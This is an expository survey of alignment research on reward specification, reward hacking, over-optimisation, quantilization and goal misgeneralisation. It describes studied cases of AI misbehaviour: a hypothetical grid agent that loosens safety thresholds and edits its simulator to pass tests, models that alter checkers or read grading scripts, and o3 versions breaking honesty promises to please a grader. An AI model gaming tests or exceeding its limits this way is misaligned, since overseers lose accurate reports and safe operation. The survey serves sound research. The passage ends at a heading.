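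People's impressions are no better as inputs. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth imagined an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. The person ranks worlds with mass graves in the news low but doesn't notice massacres that no picture shows, so the AI may learn that people prefer massacres to stay out of the news.

A goal can instead refer to the state of the world, but a change in the system's theory of the world can then leave the goal undefined. The diamond-making program, for example, can no longer identify carbon atoms after such a change. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model of what exists.

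De Blanc tested a way to translate a goal from an old model to a new one. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. A program searched for the translation that made the effects of movements and the sensor readings most similar in the two models. The best result from ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one. It gave the new right end a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, as hoped.

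This goal was easy to translate because the agent can sense the end of a corridor. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the same translation would give 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle cell, because it matches the middle cell about equally with two of the old ones. That 0.5 comes from the rule for matching models, not from anyone's values. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

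People's values mostly concern things they infer from their senses but do not observe directly, such as trees, cars and the happiness of other people. Wentworth calls these latent variables. People want others, including those they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. But some of the things people care about may not exist. If a person values the happiness of ghosts, an AI that uses the person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but an AI that uses a better model will have no ghosts in its model to make happy.

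Ghosts are an extreme case, and Wentworth thinks that concepts such as "tree" probably do correspond to patterns that any good model would contain, because we can learn about other trees by examining one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may learn the approximate meaning of many evaluative words, such as "helpful", from how people use them. Both points make the problem smaller, but they don't determine what should happen when a concept fails. Someone who stops believing in her grandmother's ghost might drop the concern, or might decide that what mattered was respecting her grandmother's wishes. The right response depends on why she cared, so any translation rule that settles the question must rest on an assumption about her values.

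### Values that resist a ranking

Even a function with well-defined inputs has to rank every pair of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who can stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty, or move to one with material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better and still not be indifferent between them. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 for moving would decide the matter, and for many people it would not. A single number for each option cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

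One solution is to use a set of utility functions and treat one option as better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Many results about a single correct function then apply to each function in the set. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that a machine eventually has to act, even when the functions rank the options differently. It must weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

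An arbitrary choice can still be acceptable when neither option is better, since picking one wrongs nobody. But a series of such choices can do harm. A person might give up moving with a $100 grant in order to stay, then give up staying to move without the grant, and end up $100 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a rule that prevents this by forbidding any option worse than one already turned down. A system that advises millions of people needs more care, since always resolving such choices in the same direction could change a society in a way its members never preferred.

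Spizzirri uses the same problem to argue more broadly that no formal object, whether a reward function or a written constitution, can by itself keep an AI aligned as it becomes more capable and enters new situations. His argument combines three claims: facts about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose, human values are plural and have no common measure, and any fixed encoding of values will stop fitting the world, partly because AI systems change it. In his view, the usual remedies undermine each other. Learning values from data requires the data to converge, which plural values prevent, while weighing plural values requires moral grounds that data cannot supply.

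The claim about facts and values has little force against a researcher who merely assumes a correct goal, because it concerns how anyone could find the right function, not whether one exists. The mutual dependence of the remedies is also less damaging than it sounds, since problems that depend on each other can sometimes be solved together, as two equations with two unknowns are. The claim that values are plural is a more serious difficulty, but Spizzirri takes it from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whose view is influential but disputed.

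Spizzirri's most interesting argument is about changing concepts. Suppose an AI must obtain consent, which its designers define as explicit approval. It then becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The definition has not changed, but it no longer protects what it was meant to protect. Spizzirri argues that updating the definition only creates a moving trap, and this seems right if the updates come from the same users. A defender could instead assume a function that always refers to what people would accept on reflection, free from the AI's influence. That function would not need updating, but it brings back the problem of defining undue influence.

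Spizzirri describes his conclusion as a limit on what these methods can achieve, and accepts that they have great practical value. His alternative, letting values develop through interaction, still requires designers to choose a training environment and criteria for success. He also concedes that checking the values that emerge would be at least as hard as checking those that designers specify.

### One function for each task

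Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are sceptical about utility functions for a whole life or society, but they accept that people are usually willing to trade values off within a particular task. A hospital manager can say how much overtime is worth paying for shorter waiting times without a view on how to rank liberty against security. Assuming a correct function is therefore much more plausible in research on a narrow task.

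The difficulty returns when one system does many tasks. Suppose an assistant can earn up to 5 points for a good tax return and up to 8 for a good poem, and it aims to maximize the total. Each score may be sensible for its own task, but the assistant now has a reason to persuade its user to ask for poems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that it should treat histories with different sequences of tasks as incomparable, so that it does each task well without preferring one task to another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. Until someone does, a researcher who assumes a correct function for each task also has to state how the system compares tasks, because adding the scores can make it favor some tasks over others even if nobody intended that.

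## How much error in the goal can the result bear

Even if some reward function could represent people's values exactly, a researcher will have only an approximation of it. A result that assumes the exact function is useful in practice only if it degrades slowly as the error grows. How much it degrades depends on the size of the error and on how hard the system searches for high scores.

Suppose an AI drafts staff rosters for a hospital and picks the one that a reward function scores highest. The function correctly scores 9,999 of every 10,000 rosters, whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining roster leaves a ward without a nurse at night, but a gap in the records makes it look unusually well staffed. Its true value is 0, but it scores 2, so the AI picks it over every other roster.

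If the AI drafts N rosters at random, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.9999^N. When that happens, the AI picks an overrated one. Otherwise all N rosters are scored accurately and the AI picks the best, whose true value averages N/(N + 1).

| Rosters drafted | Chance of an overrated one | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 |
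| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same reward function, which is excellent by the usual measures. It ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly, and its average error is 0.0002. An AI that drafts 100 rosters does very well with it, but one that drafts 100,000 does worse than a manager who picks a roster at random.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

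The roster function is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If there is no such pair, a policy change that raises the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be unhackable or hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and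 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

The robot in this example has only eight options. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can also choose at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

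The simplest version of the proof uses a coin toss. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best policy and the worst one. Some other policy is 60% of the way from worst to best by the true reward and 80% of the way by the proxy. A robot could toss a weighted coin at the start and follow the best policy with a probability of 70% and the worst otherwise. This mixture is 70% of the way from worst to best on both scales, so it is better than the other policy by the true reward but worse by the proxy. Such reversals are avoidable only if the two scales agree about every policy. The theorem also covers policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, so considering only those policies doesn't help.

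Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. A proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy leaves the dishes dirty and solves climate change, even though no robot would discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may therefore cause no trouble in practice, but an approximate reward function alone cannot guarantee safety. The guarantee must also depend on which policies the system can reach or how hard it optimises.

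A less strict definition compares the result with what people had before. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that, under this approach, hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy score earns less true reward than the base policy. The roster function also fails by this definition. Its correlation with the true value is above 0.99 on random rosters, but the roster it scores highest is worth 0, while a random one is worth 0.5 on average.

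A low average error gives no better protection. Fluri and colleagues proved that low error in training does not ensure low regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy, judged by the true goal. The average weights each plan by how often it appears in the training data, but optimisation then moves the system toward plans that rarely appeared there.

If the number of possible plans were limited, an extremely low average error would be enough. Suppose there are a million possible rosters, each equally likely to appear in training. If the average error is ε, the error on any one roster is at most 1,000,000 × ε. The AI can overrate the roster it picks and underrate the best one, so its regret is at most 2,000,000 × ε. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00000005. The roster function's average error is 4,000 times larger than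 that. A language model can choose from far more than a million answers, so the same guarantee would require an even lower average error.

### An accurate reward can be a poor teacher

Most systems that learn from human feedback use a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would score behaviour. Benchmarks mostly grade these models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks as people do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be worse for training than an inaccurate one.

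A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks answers, while training also depends on the gaps between their scores. Suppose a reward model correctly ranks four answers, giving 0 to an abusive one, 0.98 to a dull one, 0.99 to a good one and 1 to an excellent one. If the language model almost never writes abusive answers, nearly everything it writes gets almost the same score, and it has very little to learn from. A language model that is often abusive would learn quickly from the same scores, at least at first. A benchmark that tests the reward model on its own cannot detect this difference.

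Razin and colleagues measured the gaps by the variance of the scores across the answers a model is likely to write. The minimum time to raise the average reward by a given amount grows with the inverse cube root of this variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. They also proved, for a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward can take arbitrarily longer than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. For example, the inaccurate reward might rank one excellent answer first and order every pair of the other answers wrongly. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy would be 0.2%.

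In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward with more widely spread scores sometimes led to better performance than the true reward. So even when researchers assume a correct reward function, it may not be the best one to train with. But this result is about speed. An accurate reward whose scores are close together delays improvement, while the roster function leads the AI to a harmful choice.

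### Measurements of over-optimisation

The standard early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the score from the 6-billion-parameter model.

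They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is 0 when the optimised policy behaves like the original one and grows as the two diverge. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true score was close to

- d(α − βd) for choosing the best of n answers, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score is relative to the original policy, which gets 0. By the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to 0 at d = α/β. At twice the best distance, all the benefit of optimisation has gone.

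Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. Developers often add a penalty to keep a model close to its starting point, and this had about the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

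If each proxy score were the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of proxy score would add half a point to the true score on average. Optimisation would then bring smaller gains than the proxy indicated, but it would not lower the true score on average. Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall, so at least some of the proxies' errors must have been of another kind, such as rare answers with scores that are far too high.

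*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar pattern in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used as a stand-in for the truth.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

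√min(log M, K).

Increasing the divergence K helps only until it reaches about log M. Beyond that, the data cannot support more divergence, and the system risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The experiments testing this used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward, up to 300,000 comparisons, and the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the peak score, while a linear fit in M explained 57%. The pattern held, with a slightly worse fit, when added noise reversed about a third of the labels.

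The gain grows slowly. When data is the limit, doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The theory assumes that the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human judges. Real preferences have more structure, which could reduce the amount of data needed.

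*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and always finds the policy with the highest expected score. Its example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that acted at random would almost certainly do nothing so harmful.

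They proved a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a fixed reward must contain for such an agent to be safe. The limit is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the reward must cover because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable. They suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that there could be millions or billions of alternatives, which would make a safe reward infeasible.

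The theorem gives much smaller numbers under other assumptions. Suppose the chance of attaining any particular outcome is at most one in a billion, the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, and pursuing an arbitrary goal is worth about 0.01. The limit is then about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, an ordinary amount of data. The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about any other, but someone who objects to one blackout will object to most blackouts. Marklund and colleagues partly address this problem by extending the result to groups of similar outcomes.

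They also proved that, under a mild condition, even a reward with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it only slightly. In the roster example, the AI gains from drafting 100 rosters but loses by drafting 100,000.

### Planning for a flawed reward

A designer who expects errors in the goal can limit optimisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a method by Jessica Taylor called quantilization. The system starts with a base distribution, such as the rosters that human managers would write, and ranks the options in it by the reward function. It then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the highest-ranked option.

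This limits harm even if nobody knows where the reward function is wrong. A plan with probability D in the base distribution has probability at most D/q after selection. If no plan's harm is negative, expected harm can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1/q. Suppose an overrated roster costs the hospital £1 million, and the expected harm of a roster from the base distribution is £100. The expected harm is then at most £1,000 when choosing from the top 10%, and at most £10,000 when choosing from the top 1%.

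In the roster example, the harm reaches these limits because every overrated roster is in the top group. The average true value is still high, at 0.95 for the top 10% and about 0.985 for the top 1%. If q is 0.01%, the top group contains only overrated rosters.

A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that drawing N plans and taking the best is simpler and does almost as well. This makes any plan at most N times as likely as before. A penalty on KL divergence protects less, because it limits an average and not the probability of each plan. For example, choosing from the top 1% of rosters produces a divergence of about 4.6 and picks an overrated roster 1% of the time, but another policy with the same divergence could pick one about 57% of the time.

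Taylor also proved that no method has a better guarantee than quantilization if all we know about the harm is its average under the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that which method has the best guarantee depends on the direction of the error. Quantilization does when there is a limit on how far the reward function can underrate a plan. If the reward function can overrate plans only by a limited amount but underrate them without limit, either imitating the base distribution or optimising fully has a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

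Carey tried the method on three simple control tasks and games with flawed rewards. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Quantilizers beat full optimisation in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one, which involved a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Only the pinball game met the conditions for the guarantee, so the experiments only weakly support the theory.

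Repeated choices are a more serious problem. A hospital that chooses a new roster from the top 1% every day has a 97% chance of using an overrated one within a year. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, choosing each from the top 10% can make that sequence up to ten billion times as likely. The designer can avoid this by applying the method once to whole policies instead of to single actions, but then needs a base distribution over policies.

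The base distribution also has to be acceptable. If human managers already leave a ward unstaffed in one of every 100 rosters, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% could do so every time and stay within the limit. Quantilization therefore replaces the assumption that the reward function is correct with the assumption that ordinary behaviour does little harm on average. The second assumption is usually easier to defend, though it still depends on what counts as harm.

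### Whether language models already supply the values

These methods all need a reasonably good specification to start from. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models were close to providing one. He distinguished a machine that understands human values from a function that people can use to judge outcomes. A machine might understand what people want but lie about it or stay silent. People could ask GPT-4, however, which outcomes were good or bad, and its answers were about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

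Barnett expected later models to do this for pictures and other inputs as well as text, so that people could use their answers as an adequate "human value function". He did not think this would make an AI care about the function, which is a separate problem. But he thought MIRI's researchers had once expected both problems to be hard and should now be more optimistic. As evidence, he quoted a 2017 talk in which Soares described how to make sure that people specify the correct objectives as a serious question.

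Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the right goal into the machine's preferences. One commenter suggested that the real disagreement was about how much a short instruction such as "ask GPT what's good" could achieve. Another objected that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others thought this comparison was unfair, because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

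Barnett was right that a usable function is more than understanding, and that people once had nothing like it. But his standard was an average person's judgment on ordinary questions, and a powerful optimiser needs more than that. Vojta Kovarik made this point in the same discussion, asking whether a model's regard for people's preferences would survive much stronger optimisation. An average person's judgment might be correct for 9,999 rosters in 10,000 and still be useless as a target for an AI that drafts 100,000.

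Researchers disagree about how much progress this is. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, said that training on human text produces models that understand human values "fairly innately". Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that developers can improve their safeguards step by step, but said they were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman.

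By 2026 critics of the optimistic view were also citing jailbreaks, texts that get a model to ignore its usual restraints. They argued that if a text can switch a model into an unaligned mode, the model has not internalised the values, so the problem of loading values into a machine remains unsolved. Defenders replied that a model can describe values without holding them, just as a person can describe the values of strangers without sharing them. They added that the model's description could be useful even if someone can trick the model, especially if other parts of the system can detect tricks.

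This reply rebuts the argument about internalising values, but jailbreaks are also evidence about the description. A jailbreak that makes a model approve of a harmful plan is an input for which the value function gives the wrong answer. People find such inputs by searching for them, and a planner rewarded for the model's approval would search for them too. It could do so without intending to deceive anyone, by keeping whatever wording scored best.

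### Judging questions without familiar answers

Research proposals are a harder test than ordinary moral questions, which are favourable because people have written so much about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked language models to choose between the AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

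With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing and may be partly luck, since it was the best of several models' scores. The rerun gives no sign that newer models are better at this. Even the estimate for humans implies disagreement on almost a quarter of the pairs, which limits how exact any specification of good research could be.

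*IdeaTaste* (2026) measured how closely research proposals written by models resemble the work of a whole research community. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing research, the models fell well short of matching that work. They were better at finding the directions that researchers pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches. Better ideas do not seem to explain the gap, because experts in a blinded review gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

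### What this accuracy is good for

A judge that is right 60% of the time can help sort a pile of proposals before people read them, since a mistake only wastes some reading time. It should not decide on its own which safety research gets funding. Using it as a training reward would be even worse, because the system being trained would learn to write proposals that the judge overrates.

Language models are much better on familiar questions, where they can compare a few options for a person to check. If a judge overrates a share p of the options and we take the one it rates highest out of N random ones, the probability of a bad choice is at most N × p. If p is 1 in 10,000 and the acceptable risk is 1 in 1,000, the system can compare up to ten options.

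To be 95% confident that a judge overrates fewer than 1 in 10,000 options, a tester would have to check about 30,000 random options and find none overrated. A judge that made no mistakes on a test of 92 options could still overrate 3% of options in general, and at that rate the option it rated highest out of ten would be a bad choice more than a quarter of the time.

Even a long test covers only the options the system produced at the time. Training against the judge changes what the system produces, so the tester has to collect new human judgments as training goes on. For learned rewards in general, Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend training a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

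## Does a correct reward produce an agent with the right goal?

Training can go wrong even when the reward is correct. To study how, researchers often assume a correct reward and ask what kind of agent it produces. This assumption has been useful because several experiments with correct rewards have produced agents with the wrong goal.

### The two-step plan

Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) quotes an interview in which Paul Christiano described a two-step plan. The first step is to develop an objective that captures what people want "well enough to be getting on with". The second is to build a system that has internalised this objective and optimises for nothing else. These steps correspond to outer and inner alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues distinguished in 2019. Christiano didn't think anyone could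 look at an AI system and say which part was which. He thought the terms mostly suited this particular strategy.

How good the first objective has to be depends on how the plan uses it. A reward is correct in a weak sense if it gives the right score to everything that happens in training, and in a strong sense if a very capable agent could safely maximise it in any situation. Most experiments need only weak correctness. The second step of the plan needs something close to strong correctness, because a system that optimises only for the objective will exploit any errors in it. Christiano told Turner that the reward need not be exact, as long as the agent can't predict where the reward departs from what people want.

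### The coin and the wall

The standard experiment comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* followed the same procedure and trained its agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps.

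Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still competently reached the right-hand end of the level, but often without collecting the coin. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The reward was right in every level, and a short argument shows why that did not help. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average update to the agent is

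E[R(τ) ∇log π(τ)],

where τ is one complete run through a level, R(τ) is the reward for that run, and ∇log π(τ) is the change to the agent that would make the run more likely. Now imagine a second reward function that gives 10 for reaching the spot by the right-hand wall, whether or not there is a coin. In the training levels it gives every run the same number as the first function does. The updates are therefore identical, and so are the trained agents. The correct function also has the right answer for a coin in the middle of a level, but training never asks for it.

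Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ran past the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues replicated the failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* reports another remedy, in which an agent kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no reward there. It also learned to go for the coin. Both remedies depend on someone suspecting that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level.

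### The starting model can decide

If two strategies earn the same reward, the one that the model already favours has an advantage. Suppose a language model has three ways of handling a programming task. It tries to do what the user wants 6% of the time, works out what the automatic tests check 4% of the time, and fails the other 90%. The tests are accurate, so both of the first two strategies pass them and earn 1, while failure earns 0. Let each strategy have a score θ, with its probability proportional to e^θ. Simple reinforcement learning changes the scores at the rate

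dθᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − J),

where pᵢ is the strategy's current probability, rᵢ is its reward and J is the average reward. The two successful strategies have the same rᵢ − J, but the more common one gets the bigger push. By the time the model succeeds 99% of the time, it tries to do what the user wants in about 91.5% of cases and works out what the tests check in about 7.5%. If the starting shares had been the other way round, the same reward would have produced a model that mostly studies the tests.

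Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics and argues for more attention to the state of a model before heavy reinforcement learning begins. Earlier training can leave bad habits for the reward to amplify. In Wang's (2026) test setting, Countdown-Code, a model can either solve a mathematical problem or alter the program that checks the answer. Models learned to cheat while imitating examples, before any reinforcement learning, even when only a small fraction of the examples contained cheating.

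### Perfect labels, worse behaviour

The CoinRun agent failed because the levels changed after training. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, produced a failure without such a change. They had a language model write code under an instruction that encouraged it to cheat on the tests, discarded the answers in which it cheated, and trained the model on the rest with the instruction removed. Afterwards the model cheated more, even on tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

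The final answers were honest, but much of the reasoning before them was about the tests. Azarbal and colleagues found that the model mentioned a test case in 50% of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. Training on a response makes all of it more likely, including the reasoning. The model probably learned to think about passing tests, and this probably affected its later behaviour more than the honest answers did.

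If a correct reward must also penalise such reasoning, it has to score how the model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself, which is far more than most training research assumes. It is also hard to say what score the reasoning should get, because noticing that a test is wrong is useful to an honest programmer as well as to a cheat.

A later method, recontextualization, uses the same mechanism for a better purpose. As Azarbal describes it, a model generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, and training then pairs those answers with more permissive prompts. The model learns to avoid misbehaviour even when the prompt allows it.

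A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reframing a task can change what a model learns from the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that training a model on obvious cheating makes it misbehave in other situations too. "Inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, partly prevents this. The model still earns reward for cheating, but it no longer has to go against its instructions. The study used a flawed reward, so it didn't test a correct one, but it did show that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that inoculation prompting can let a model with good motivations score nearly as well as one that will do anything for reward, which would make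 training less likely to replace the first with the second.

### Traits that spread without a reward

A trait can become more common in training even if nobody rewards it. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the size of the change. In its simplest form it is

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) / w̄.

Here s is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, s̄ is the share of responses that have it, w is how strongly selection favours a response, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones sound confident. If training kept only the correct answers, the share of confident answers would rise from 50% to 60% in one round, even though the reward was only for correctness and was accurate.

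*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a simulation where a hidden quality variable determined the reward. The trait was correlated with quality but was not part of the reward function. The equation tracked the level of the trait very closely over repeated updates. However, training cannot select for a trait that no response has, even if that trait would have been strongly correlated with quality.

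Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Varied training may be one such pressure. The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit that works in only one of a thousand environments is reinforced only there, while a strategy of finding out what earns reward is reinforced in all of them. In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough.

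The remedy for CoinRun, moving the coin around, teaches an agent to tell the coin from the wall. But it can't teach the agent to pursue the coin rather than the reward for collecting it, because both goals lead to the same behaviour in every level. If the hypothesis is right, adding variety could stop the agent from confusing the coin with the wall but make it more likely to pursue the reward.

### Models that side with their grader

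Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for the second confusion in language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what developers want, a skilled reward-seeker behaves just like an aligned model, so training on that reward doesn't favor the aligned model.

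To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. For the other, they reversed the two preferences. Describing only the grader had not worked in earlier trials, because the models inferred that other people wanted the same thing.

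They first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The difference in log-odds, a measure that allows for different starting rates, grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2.

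A second set of tests makes it less likely that the late version had simply become more responsive to any document. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and a fictional EU law on matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents instead set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

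These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make models more reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about the effect of correct rewards, because nobody has established that the rewards in the o3 run were correct. Some versions of o3 searched for and read the scripts that graded them, so cheating may sometimes have earned reward. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat. Their average shift toward the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so flawed rewards could account for part of the rise in o3. A comparable run with fully verified rewards would show how much of that rise remains.

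### Turner's case against the split

Turner objects to the two-step plan even when it works. Suppose designers want diamonds, so they reward plans according to how many diamonds an intelligent person expects each plan to produce. If the second step succeeds, the agent cares about that person's expectations, not about diamonds themselves. It will therefore prefer a plan that looks excellent but produces no diamonds over one that looks good and produces a few.

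The designers must then build both a superintelligence that tries to fool its grader and a grader that it can't fool. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective will give high scores to some plans that have nothing to do with what the designers meant to measure. He compares the approach to making an AI that cares only about toasters, then arranging the world so that it can make toasters only by making diamonds.

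In Turner's alternative, a reward determines an update to the network, and the update makes some ways of thinking more likely. The network doesn't read the reward as a description of a goal and adopt it. He compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifted paws aren't the trainer's goal, but rewarding them is a good way to teach the dog to stand.

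Turner also cites humans as evidence. The brain has circuits that produce reward, yet a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising that reward. Turner infers that human values arose through what the two-step plan would count as a failure of inner alignment. He estimates that this is only about one bit of evidence against the plan, which doubles the odds against it. That seems reasonable, since brains and neural networks differ in many ways and nobody designed the brain's rewards to express a goal.

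### What defenders of the split can keep

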